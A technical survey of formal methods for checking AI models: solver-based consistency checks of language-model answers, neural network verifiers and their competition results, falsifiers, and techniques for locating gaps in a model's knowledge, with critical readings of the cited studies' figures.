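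Kassner and colleagues partly guard against this with weaker rules that run in reverse, such as "if it has a tail, it is a dog, or a cat, or ...", listing every animal in their collection that has a tail. A system that accepts that something has a tail then breaks a rule if it denies that the thing is any of these animals. Their language model, Macaw, instead accepted too many statements. It accepted about 98% of the true statements about 85 animals and plants, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. One of the false ones was that a poodle is a bathroom. Its violation rate was about 28%. The rate is most informative for models like Macaw that accept too much. For a model that accepts few statements, it needs to be read alongside the share of questions the model answered.

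### Contradictions between answers to related questions

Contradictions are easiest to find when several questions concern the same premises. In one case file from the benchmark that Salla and colleagues published in April 2026, a model answers that meetings A and B can overlap, and later that no overlap exceeds the room's capacity. The premises imply that an overlap between A and B would. Each answer sounds reasonable on its own, and the solver finds the conflict only by combining them with the premises. Where a solver cannot return the conflicting statements itself, the team finds them by deletion.

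Without the solver, the five models that the team tested most thoroughly answered 74–80% of the questions correctly, but only 46–56% of their sets of answers were consistent with the premises. Taking a majority vote over 20 attempts at each question raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, from 80% to 86%, but raised its share of consistent sets only from 56% to 63%, because the vote treats each question separately. Checking each answer against the earlier ones, and replacing it with "unknown" if they conflicted, raised that share to 88%. This took 1.3 times as long as answering directly, while voting took 2.75 times as long.

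Some of the paper's figures appear to conflict. Its "revision cost" is the average number of commitments that must change to make a set consistent, which is in effect the lower bound on errors described above. DeepSeek-R1 without the solver has a revision cost of 1.9. But a set has about five questions, so a model with 80% accuracy gives about one wrong answer per set, and the lower bound cannot exceed that number. The figures would be compatible if the average covers only the inconsistent sets. A second table also gives DeepSeek-R1 a different starting point, with 68% accuracy and 62% of sets consistent. Both tables show an improvement, but its exact size is uncertain.

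In a manual review, about 93% of the sampled answers were translated correctly into logic. When translation failed, the system recorded "unknown", which avoids false alarms but can hide real contradictions.

Grouping questions that must all have the same answer can reveal some contradictions without a solver. In *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) generated 119 such groups from a small hierarchy of medical specialists in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. One group asks whether a surgeon is a medical specialist, whether a surgeon is a type of medical specialist, and whether every surgeon is a medical specialist. Mixed answers are a contradiction, while answering "no" to all three suggests the model lacks the fact. The models very rarely got every question in a group wrong, so they had some of the relevant knowledge but did not apply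 it consistently.

The team also wrote ten workplace policies, such as one that lets only pediatric surgeons operate on children, and asked 14 questions about each. Two of the nine models, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, answered only about 14% of the questions incorrectly, but gave a mixture of right and wrong answers for 60% and 40% of the policies, respectively. Much of the difference arises because each policy had 14 questions that a model could get wrong. If errors at that rate were independent, about 87% of the policies would have at least one wrong answer, so these models' errors were concentrated in fewer policies than expected by chance.

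#### Moral answers

Moral advice is harder to check, because answers are long and full of qualifications. In *Incoherent by Design?* (August 2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum tried to check it with modal logic, which adds operators for "necessarily", "possibly" and "it is obligatory that" to ordinary logic. They wrote four dilemmas, including one about whether to tell a dying mother with dementia that her husband is at the shop, when he died five years ago. For each dilemma they wrote three prompts that appeal to duty, three to consequences and three to character. Three small open models each answered all 36 prompts, giving 108 responses. Researchers and agents based on Google's Gemini translated the responses into logic, and the team compared each response with the other two from the same model, dilemma and school of ethics.

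The paper's abstract highlights contradiction rates of up to 78%. The 78% comes from the dementia dilemma with duty-based prompts, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Adding up the results for every dilemma and school gives 19 conflicting pairs out of 108, or about 18%.

Even 18% may be too high, because some of the conflicts appear to come from the translation. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B first answers that the morality of the lie depends on motivations and consequences, then that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as an inconsistency because the two criteria do not mean the same thing. But both can be true, so a solver would find no contradiction. In another example, the model calls it "morally justifiable" to spend a library budget on small rural branches. The translation turns this into an obligation, which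 conflicts with a response that allows the manager to favour busy branches, although the original answer did not rule out favouring them.

The prompts are also worded to favor different answers. One describes the lie as violating a universal duty, and another describes telling the truth as rigid rule-following that harms a vulnerable person. A model that agrees somewhat with each framing may be easily swayed without contradicting itself.

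### Checking reasoning steps and facts

A model's reasoning can contradict its premises even when its final answer is right. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, can check whether each step follows from the premises by assuming the step is false and looking for a contradiction. Suppose the premises are that a swallow is a bird and that no bird has gills. To check the step "a swallow has no gills", the prover assumes that a swallow has gills. This contradicts the premises, so the step follows from them. The premises neither prove nor refute "a swallow migrates", so that step would be unsupported but not contradictory.

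*Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, December 2025) applied this method to 10,830 answers from ten models working through 1,083 logic problems. GPT-4o translated the premises, steps and conclusion into formal logic in one pass, and the prover Vampire checked each step. The program then checked whether the proved steps were enough to establish the conclusion. In one case, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo would have passed a test of final answers because its conclusion was right, but it had reached that conclusion through two unsupported steps and one that contradicted the premises.

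The team compared the verdicts with human labels on 600 sampled answers, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to "true", "false" and "unknown". The prover scored 94, 91 and 84 on the three datasets. When asked to judge the steps themselves, GPT-4o scored between 45 and 49, and DeepSeek-R1 between 38 and 61. The paper reports an average lead of more than 42 points for the prover, but its lead over DeepSeek-R1 on the easiest dataset was 33.

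These results depend on knowing the correct answers in advance. The system accepts a translation only if the prover's verdict on the conclusion matches the known answer. Otherwise it translates again, up to three attempts in total. About 1% of cases still failed on the two datasets with simple, regular sentences, compared with about 32% on FOLIO, whose sentences are closer to everyday English. Some of the FOLIO failures come from mistakes in the dataset, but Zheng and colleagues attribute most to bad translations. Outside a benchmark there is no known answer to compare with, and the prover would return definite verdicts on many mistranslated arguments.

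Checking a model only against itself, or against given premises, cannot expose false beliefs about the world that are consistent with each other. *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a reasoner to generate test questions. The program collects facts from sources such as Wikipedia and derives new ones with simple rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. For example, if one place is in a second and the second is in a third, the first is in the third. If one writer influenced another, the second was influenced by the first. Chaining the rules produces questions that probably appear in no existing test, along with their answers. The program also reverses the wording of some questions, so that the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no".

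The model has to list the facts behind its answer, and the program compares them with the facts in the program's database. It divides the number of matching items by the number of distinct items across both lists, and counts the answer as a hallucination if the result is below a threshold. By this measure, six models hallucinated in 24.7% to 59.8% of their responses. Questions about time were among the hardest, and *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025) adds temporal logic to the method to handle them.

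The scoring penalizes answers that include true facts missing from the database, which can produce false alarms. It also counts refusals as correct, so a model can improve its result by answering less, as it can with the violation rate. Errors in the starting facts can also carry over into the answer key. To illustrate the rule for negation, Li and colleagues start from the statement that Haruki Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature and derive that "Murakami did not win" is false. The inference is valid, but Bob Dylan won that prize, so a test built on it would mark the correct answer wrong.

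### Asking models to find contradictions themselves

Much of this machinery would be unnecessary if models could reliably notice contradictions in what they read. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested sixteen open models with up to 27 billion parameters in November 2026. Each prompt contained a chain of five rules, "if X₀ then X₁" and so on up to X₅, plus at least one irrelevant rule. It also stated that X₀ is true and X₂ is false, and asked whether X₅ is true. X₀ and the first two rules imply that X₂ is true, so the premises contradict each other, and the expected answer was "Indeterminate". The contradiction is in the middle of the chain, so a model cannot find it by only comparing the question with the premises.

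The seven models trained to answer directly gave the expected answer in 0–0.3% of trials, while the nine trained to reason before answering ranged from 7.5% to 72.5%. Most of the sixteen could follow a chain of 128 rules almost perfectly when there was no contradiction, so long arguments were not the problem. Several of the smaller reasoning models did better when the contradiction came at the end of the prompt, but two of the larger ones did better when it came first.

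Some of these failures may be due to unclear instructions. The prompt offered "True", "False" and "Indeterminate" as answers but did not specify which to choose if the premises conflict. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so "True" is a defensible answer. The benchmark also has no consistent problems for which "Indeterminate" is correct, so it cannot distinguish a model that misses contradictions from one that rarely chooses that option. Islam and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

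The results apply to these sixteen models and this prompt, and the team tested none of the leading commercial models. o4-mini's results on spatial relations, described earlier, show that some models can reliably spot small contradictions when asked directly.

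## Finding unwanted behaviour in a neural network

The designers of a neural network that steers an aircraft or labels images want to know whether any input in a given range leads to an output they have forbidden. A solver can't answer this by comparing the network's statements, because it doesn't make any. Testing can't settle the question either, because even a narrow range usually contains far more inputs than anyone could try. A verifier can settle it because it reasons about whole regions of inputs at once.

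### How a verifier decides a property

As in the loan-scoring example, the verifier negates the property and searches for an input that satisfies the negation. For the property "the output never exceeds 0.6", it searches for an input whose output is above 0.6. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

Consider a network with one input *x* between 0 and 1 and two ReLU units, where ReLU(*z*) means max(0, *z*):

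*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1)

The quickest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest possible values at each step. The first unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. The sum 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit also outputs a value between 0 and 1. The upper bound on *y* is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, which does not rule out outputs above 0.6. The bound is loose because no single input produces both the 1 and the 0. The first unit outputs 1 only when *x* = 1, and the second outputs 0 only when *x* is at most 0.5.

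The verifier now splits the problem. The first unit never receives a negative number, so it always outputs *x*. The second is undecided, since its sum can have either sign, and the sign changes at *x* = 0.5:

- For *x* up to 0.5, the second unit outputs 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 0.5.
- For *x* from 0.5 upwards, it outputs 2*x* − 1, so *y* = *x* − (2*x* − 1) = 1 − *x*, which is also at most 0.5.

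No input makes *y* greater than 0.5, which proves "*y* ≤ 0.6". The property "*y* ≤ 0.4" is false, and *x* = 0.5 is a counterexample.

The split works only because the verifier simplifies the formula in each half. Without this simplification, interval arithmetic on the upper half would still give a bound of 1. Modern tools therefore carry linear formulas through the network instead of intervals. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains this method for the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, which encloses each undecided unit between straight lines. For any slope *a* from 0 to 1, ReLU(*z*) is at least *az*, so in the example *y* is at most *x* − *a*(2*x* − 1). Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a bound of 1, but with *a* = 0.5 the *x* cancels and the bound is 0.5 for every input, without any split. The tool tunes the slopes automatically.

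In larger networks, good slopes are often not enough. The verifier then alternates between bounding and splitting, a method called *branch and bound*. It discards each part of the problem that the bounds settle and splits the rest again. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

### Why the cost grows

Only undecided units add cases, but each one can double the number, so 30 of them can produce about a billion. A verifier can split the input ranges instead of the units. This works well for a network with five inputs, where halving every range gives 32 parts. But a small colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving every range gives 2³⁰⁷² parts.

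The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so a method that was fast on all of them would also be fast on every SAT problem. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester designed a set of test problems by building a network from each of 100 random logical formulas. Some permitted input produces a particular output only if the formula is satisfiable, so verifying the network shows whether the formula is satisfiable.

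How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the network is written. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove. So a verifier running out of time does not show that the network's behaviour is suspicious.

The field's best-known test comes from Guy Katz and colleagues, who published the SMT solver Reluplex in 2017 and applied it to ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The current version of the test has 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each, and in 2025 three tools solved all of them. They found counterexamples in 47 of the checks.

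### What verifiers can do now

Researchers compare their tools every year at VNN-COMP, a competition where the organisers run every entry on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the roughly 2,700 problems in the main track, each with a proof or a counterexample. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks from both tracks.

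| Benchmark in 2025 | Parameters | What the property covers | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP, a sentence classifier | 4,000 | a region around a reworded sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | tiny camera movements | 99 of 100 |
| VGGNet-16, photographs | 138 million | changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
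| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | small changes to the pixels | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | small changes to the pixels | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | small changes to the pixels | 125 of 200 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier settled every problem for VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. This is partly because the designers of the transformer benchmark removed the problems that a simple method could solve. Difficulty also depends on how far the inputs may vary, and some of the VGGNet-16 properties let only one pixel change. In MetaRoom, a typical camera movement is a hundredth of a millimetre, so a near-perfect score there is weak evidence of how a network would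 behave in a robot that walks through a room.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and a larger main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. On CIFAR-100, its total rose from 129 to 160 out of 200. The overall figures make the tools look somewhat better than they are, since nearly a third of the problems come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny.

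The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems with no penalties for wrong answers. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Building a competitive verifier now takes much less effort than it used to, though the underlying problem is as hard as before.

Verifiers still time out on some checks, even for networks trained specifically to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image classifiers and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks. It ran out of time on 2,994, about 5%. Two of the classifiers had the same design but different widths. The wider one labelled 85.4% of test images correctly, against 83.5% for the narrower one, but the verifier could prove that the label was both correct and stable under small changes to the image for only 60.3% of the images, against 66.0%.

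The proved share depends on the verifier as well as the network, so the wider network's lower share doesn't mean that it is more fragile. The verifier timed out on 14.3% of its checks of the wider network, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. If every unfinished check had ended in a proof, the wider network would have been ahead, with 74.6% proved compared with 72.6%.

Tools can also check a growing range of properties. Checking that "the score never falls when income rises" requires comparing two runs of the same network. Before 2026, the competition's standard file format could not express such comparisons directly. The new version can, and one of the new benchmarks tests properties of this type on the ACAS Xu networks.

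### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they have bugs. Anyone can catch an incorrect counterexample by running the network on the proposed input, but incorrect proofs are harder to catch because competition organisers usually don't know the right answer. They accept a proof unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample, so the number of errors they count is a lower bound on the true number.

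SoundnessBench tests neural network verifiers on problems whose answers are known. Its designers trained networks to have hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. In 2025, all 50 problems had a counterexample, but NeuralSAT incorrectly verified 12 of the properties and CORA incorrectly verified 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though the team behind it had also designed the benchmark.

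In 2026, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty. α,β-CROWN received one and NeuralSAT received 94. These counts combine false proofs and invalid counterexamples. A new tool called Agate received the most, 955, at least partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

Rounding causes some of the disputes. The organisers found in 2025 that some inputs broke a property on one computer but not on another, so they scored the competition twice. The 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench earned points when the scoring allowed no tolerance for rounding, and penalties when it allowed a tolerance of one millionth. But a tolerance can also create disputes. If the limit is 0.5 and the largest possible output is exactly 0.5, one tool can correctly prove the property while another finds an input that counts as a violation only because of the tolerance. Under the 2026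 rules, a tool still earns full points for an input whose output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, but that input can't overturn another tool's proof.

A more thorough remedy is to make each verifier write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, a reported proof is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. This matters when engineers use the result to decide that they can stop looking for faults.

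### Asking similar questions again

Engineers usually run a verifier more than once. To find how much noise a classifier tolerates, for example, they check one noise level, then a higher or lower one depending on the result, and keep narrowing the range. Most verifiers start from scratch each time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to reuse part of the work from earlier checks.

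When the verifier finds that a combination of cases is impossible, such as "unit 3 is on and unit 8 is off", it records the combination as a *conflict*, which isn't necessarily minimal. During later searches, a SAT solver compares the current cases with the stored conflicts, so it can discard a branch at once or infer that a unit must be on or off.

The verifier can safely reuse a result only if the network is the same and the new ranges of inputs and forbidden outputs lie within the old ones. In the toy network, neither half of the input range can produce an output above 0.6. The verifier can reuse that result when it looks for outputs above 0.7, or when it restricts *x* to values between 0.2 and 0.8. It can't reuse the result when it looks for outputs above 0.4, because the network can produce such an output.

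Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, looking for the largest amount of noise that leaves each image's label unchanged. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185, which still left most of them unsolved.

The gain was larger on 491 questions from a counterexample-guided loop that trains a network to certify the safe docking of a spacecraft. When a question took too long, the verifier split the input range and reused the conflicts from the whole range on each part. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. However, this saving came from reusing conflicts within each question. Once the loop retrains the network, its weights change and the old conflicts are no longer guaranteed to hold. Earlier methods do reuse information after a network changes, but mostly as a hint about which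 cases to split first.

### Searching without proving

A verifier for a self-driving car would need the property it checks to be written as inequalities over pixels, but the property people care about is that the car doesn't crash. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem with a falsifier that tests the whole car in a simulator. The falsifier varies features of the scene, such as the positions of other cars, rather than pixels, and looks for a simulation in which the car crashes.

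The user describes the possible scenes in a small programming language and writes the requirement in a logic that can refer to time. After each simulation, a monitor calculates how close the car came to breaking the requirement. Some samplers use this score to choose the next scene, so the search moves towards failures. The program collects the failures in a table, where engineers can look for shared features.

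In one test, a car had to drive around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle, using a neural network to estimate the distance to the cones. The falsifier could vary the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the speed and reaction time of the car. It found, without anyone having to suspect orange vehicles in advance, that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The car then changed lanes too late and crashed. The finding suggests which images are missing from the training data. The same group has also retrained a network on failures of this kind.

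In another test, a controller trained for 100,000 episodes to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The falsifier then tried 1,000 settings of the cart, and the controller failed in 38 of them (3.8%). This is not an estimate of how often the controller would fail in use, because the falsifier steered its search towards failures.

If a falsifier finds no violation, that proves nothing about the inputs it didn't try. SobolBox, a falsifier that took part in the 2025 competition, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as safe if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". On safeNLP, SobolBox declared 795 of the 1,080 properties safe. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of the same 1,080 properties, so at most 433 can hold, and at least 362 of SobolBox's "safe" verdicts were wrong.

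Most verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples, because it takes little computation and often succeeds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the 2026 competition, searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, then tries to prove the property from linear bounds without splitting the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for the winner, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. A full verifier's extra computation is for proving that no failures remain, so a team that mainly wants failures to train on may get most of them from a simple search.

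### Why language models are out of reach

No current verifier can prove an open-ended property of a large language model, such as "it never gives harmful medical advice". None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe involves a network that writes text. The closest is safeNLP, which covers two tasks relevant to chatbots: recognising when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and handling medical questions.

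In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a much smaller network with 128 hidden units sorts into one of two classes. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. The verifier checks whether the small network gives the right class everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The verifier found a counterexample in 60% of the boxes, even though the designers had trained the network to resist them. These counterexamples are hard to interpret because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

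Extending this to a whole language model faces several obstacles, and the most basic is stating the property to be proved. Dreossi and colleagues include conversation among the tasks for which a formal specification is "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write. The improvement in language models since 2019 doesn't provide a way to write "harmful" as an inequality. An engineer could use a second model to classify what is harmful, but a proof would then cover only that model's classifications, including its mistakes.

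Today's language models are also much harder to analyse. They are transformers, which rely on curved functions and on products of computed values, and these don't split into linear cases. The transformers in the competition process images and have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Even so, α,β-CROWN settled only 125 of the 200 problems in 2025. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, while large language models have billions.

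Finally, a language model produces its answer one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it. If two continuations are plausible at every step, a 100-word answer has about 10³⁰ possible versions, too many to check one by one. One approach is to limit what the check covers, as *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) does with a logic for statements about probabilities over time. The result then gives no guarantee about text outside that limit.

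To address the problem of scale, NeuralSAT's developers proposed ZonoGPT in 2026 as a step towards verifying large GPT models. If such methods succeed, they will probably prove narrow properties first, such as that a small change to a model's internal representation of a prompt doesn't alter the next word it predicts.

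## Finding what a model does not know

Solvers find contradictions and verifiers find forbidden outputs, but neither finds statements that the model leaves undecided, because an undecided statement breaks no rule. To find these gaps, someone has to list the statements that the model should be able to classify as true or false. A program then checks which of them are undecided and whether the model already contains enough information to decide them.

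### Gaps that deduction can fill and gaps that need data

Suppose the swallow model no longer has its two false beliefs and now has only the belief that a swallow is a bird and the rule that every bird lays eggs. When a researcher asks whether a swallow lays eggs and whether it migrates, the model answers "I don't know" both times. Deduction can fill the gap about eggs, because the answer follows from the belief and the rule, but filling the gap about migration takes new data because neither bears on it.

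A solver can tell these cases apart with the same test that a prover uses to check a reasoning step. Adding "a swallow does not lay eggs" to the model's beliefs and rules produces a contradiction, which proves that a swallow lays eggs. Adding "a swallow migrates" or its negation produces no contradiction, so the beliefs and rules do not settle whether a swallow migrates. If a statement and its negation both produce a contradiction, the beliefs were already inconsistent, as the model's original beliefs about the swallow were. Engineers using a classical reasoner have to repair such beliefs before looking for gaps.

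Language models often guess when they do not know the answer. Zheng and colleagues wrote 3,000 questions that no model could answer, such as who leads a given country in 2040 or where an invented person was born. They tested 26 models from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones made up answers more often. Models that did well on answerable questions were not reliably better at declining the unanswerable ones. The correlation between the two was 0.34 when the prompt contained worked examples, which is not statistically significant for 26 models. It rose to 0.62 when the examples included two "unsure" answers, so how often a model answers "unsure" depends partly on the prompt.

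### Why a missing fact is not a false one

A railway timetable is meant to be complete, so we can infer that a train it doesn't list doesn't run. This inference relies on a *closed-world* reading of the timetable. Wikidata is incomplete, so a person with no spouse listed there may well be married. Ontology reasoners use the *open-world* reading, which treats a statement as undecided if it is neither recorded nor derivable.

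The closed-world reading leaves no gaps, because it counts everything the program can't derive as false. If the program can't derive that the swallow migrates, it would conclude that the swallow does not, and an engineer who trained a model on that conclusion would teach it a falsehood. The closed-world reading is safe only for lists that someone has made sure are complete, such as the members of the European Union.

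### True, false, both or neither

In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap described how a computer could reason with information that is incomplete or contradictory. The computer keeps evidence for a statement separate from evidence against it, so each statement gets one of four labels:

- *true*, if there is evidence only for it;
- *false*, if there is evidence only against it;
- *both*, if there is evidence on each side, which is a contradiction;
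- *neither*, if there is no evidence, which is a gap.

Under the model's original beliefs about the swallow, "it has gills" gets the label "both", because the model asserts it and the rule about birds refutes it. "It migrates" gets "neither". The logic is *paraconsistent*, meaning that a contradiction does not make every other statement provable, so the contradiction about gills does not affect the label for "it migrates".

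*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara et al., 2026) builds a language model into a logic of this kind. When the reasoner needs the truth value of a basic statement, it asks the model in one prompt whether it can verify the statement and in another whether it can refute it. The reasoner stores both answers so that the value can't change during a proof. The soundness and completeness in the title apply to the reasoning from these answers, not to the answers themselves.

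Six models judged 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two factual benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA. The program abstained whenever the label was "both" or "neither". On the remaining pairs, its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to true and false statements, was on average 0.062 higher than when the same models judged each pair true or false. However, it gave a verdict on only about 54% of the pairs and took more than twice as long. The comparison also favours the new method, because the baseline had to answer everything. The experiment did not include a judge that answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, which might have improved the score as much.

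The labels also reflect how each model tends to respond to prompts. On SimpleQA, the GPT models put 59% of statements under "both" and only 0.1% under "neither", while the Claude models put 20% under "both" and 30% under "neither". The GPT models probably tended to go along with whatever each prompt suggested, since it is unlikely that they held contradictory information on most of these facts and lacked information on almost none.

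A statement can be labelled "neither" for reasons other than missing knowledge. A model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it. A statement about "compound7" would get the same label if the model knows the substance only by another name. More data would not help in either case.

Allen and colleagues also tried the system on medicines. They entered 200 facts, such as that Valium is a benzodiazepine, and 28 rules, some deliberately false, such as that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The reasoner derived 712 further statements and checked each one with GPT-4o. The reasoner labelled 92 of them "both", because the rules implied them and GPT-4o refuted them, and two "neither". The 92 included claims that 25 opioids are not addictive. An ordinary consistency check would have missed these errors, because the false rules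 don't contradict the other rules or facts. But the planted errors contradict well-known medical facts, and the method can't catch an error that GPT-4o also makes.

### Testing a model against a knowledge graph

A program can also look for gaps by taking facts from outside the model. *Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models* (Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay, 2024) describes KonTest, a program that takes chains of facts about places and music from Wikidata. In one chain, Kinawley is in Ulster and Ulster is in Ireland. KonTest prompts the model about every pair in the chain in two wordings, both in separate conversations and one after the other. The answers should not depend on the wording or the order. A model that places Kinawley in Ulster and Ulster in Ireland should also place Kinawley in Ireland.

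Four models from 2023 failed 1,917 of 9,979 valid tests, or 19.2%. They failed 21.0% of the tests that changed the wording or order and 8.9% of those that required them to connect two facts. When a model failed to connect two facts, deduction could supply the right answer, since the model had already accepted both premises.

In the paper's main example, GPT-3.5 denied that Kinawley is in Ireland, and KonTest counted this as an error. But the village is in Northern Ireland, so the denial is defensible if "Ireland" means the state. False alarms are common in this kind of testing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 937 apparent failures, of which only about 60% were real. *LGMT* (2026) derives its rewordings from formulas in first-order logic to keep the logical content the same, but translation errors can still cause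 false alarms.

KonTest counts a fact as a gap if the model confirms it in neither wording. By this measure, the models lacked 16.5% of the facts on average. The result depends heavily on wording, since the models failed to confirm 26% of the facts with the first wording and 33% with the second. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) proposes measuring agreement by dividing the number of gaps found with both wordings by the number found with at least one. For KonTest this gives 290/749, or 39%. Half of the gaps found with the second wording were not found with the first, so a team that used only one wording to decide what to teach a model could easily choose the wrong facts.

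KonTest accepts only "yes" and "no" as answers, so it also can't distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that holds a false belief. Because Wikidata is incomplete, Rajan and colleagues asked only questions whose correct answer is "yes". A model that says "yes" to everything therefore appears to have no gaps. The small model Falcon had a gap of only 3.1% on places, compared with 29.6% for the much larger GPT-3.5, and Rajan and colleagues attribute this to Falcon's tendency to say "yes". *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (2022) found the same bias in small versions of the language model OPT, which could outscore larger versions that understood more.

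Rules can supply questions whose correct answer is known to be "no", even in an open world, where a fact missing from the data may still be true. If a town is in Norway, and nothing in Norway is in Ireland, then the town is not in Ireland, regardless of what Wikidata omits. Such questions would also help test KonTest's proposed repair, which combines the four models' answers and gives more weight to models with fewer wording failures. This repair reduced the average gap by 32%, while a simple majority vote increased it by 18%. But when every correct answer is "yes", any method that produces more "yes" answers reduces the gap, even if it is no better at distinguishing true statements from false ones, so including "no" questions would make the test fairer.

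### Training on deduced facts

When deduction fills a gap, the new fact can also serve as training data. *Iteratively Learning Embeddings and Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a system called IterE that does this. Many entities appear in only a few triples, and knowledge-graph models make poor predictions about them. IterE derives extra triples for these entities from rules that it learns itself.

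Like TransE, it represents each entity as a vector (a list of numbers), but it represents each relation as a matrix. Training adjusts these so that multiplying the subject's vector by the relation's matrix gives roughly the object's vector. Some rules then correspond to equations between matrices. For example, if John is Mike's parent, then Mike is John's child. Let *P* be the matrix for "has parent" and *C* the one for "has child". Multiplying Mike's vector by *P* gives John's, and multiplying that by *C* should give Mike's again. If this works for everybody, then *PC* = *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Similarly, if a street is located in Paris and Paris is located in France, then the street is located in France. The matrix *M* for a transitive relation like this one should satisfy *MM* = *M*.

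IterE can therefore score a candidate rule by how nearly its equation holds, which avoids much of the search through the graph for supporting examples. That search quickly becomes enormous. IterE trains the vectors and matrices, scores candidate rules of seven types, and uses the best ones to derive new triples about rarely mentioned entities. It then adds these triples to the training data and repeats the process. The paper reports better predictions for rarely mentioned entities, and more high-quality rules than AMIE+, a program that searches the graph directly.

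IterE's equations can't capture every difference between rules. For example, "is the capital of" implies "is located in", but not the other way round, and IterE uses the same equation for both rules, that the two matrices are equal. If a false rule gets a high score, it generates false triples, and training on them can raise the rule's score further in the next round. IterE also needs examples of false triples, which it makes by replacing part of a true triple at random, but in an open world some of these will be true.

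### Asking only the questions that remain open

Deduction can't fill some gaps in a model's knowledge, such as whether swallows migrate. Those gaps need new data, and it is hard to choose what to ask an expert because the expert's time is limited and most possible questions are redundant. *Attribute exploration* is a method for choosing questions about general rules. It comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies tables of objects and their attributes. As *A General Form of Attribute Exploration* (2012) describes it, the program asks about rules that hold in all the known examples but do not follow from the rules the expert has already accepted. The expert either accepts the rule or gives a counterexample, which the program adds to the table.

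For example, suppose the attributes are "bird", "flies" and "lays eggs", and the program knows two animals. The swallow has all three attributes, and the trout only lays eggs. The program goes through the possible conditions in a fixed order. For each condition, it finds the known animals that meet it and proposes that all animals meeting it also have every other attribute these known animals share.

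1. With no condition at all, both animals lay eggs, so the program asks whether everything lays eggs. The expert answers no and gives the bat, which flies but is not a bird and does not lay eggs.
2. The only known animal that flies and lays eggs is the swallow, so the program asks whether everything that does both is a bird. The expert gives the bee.
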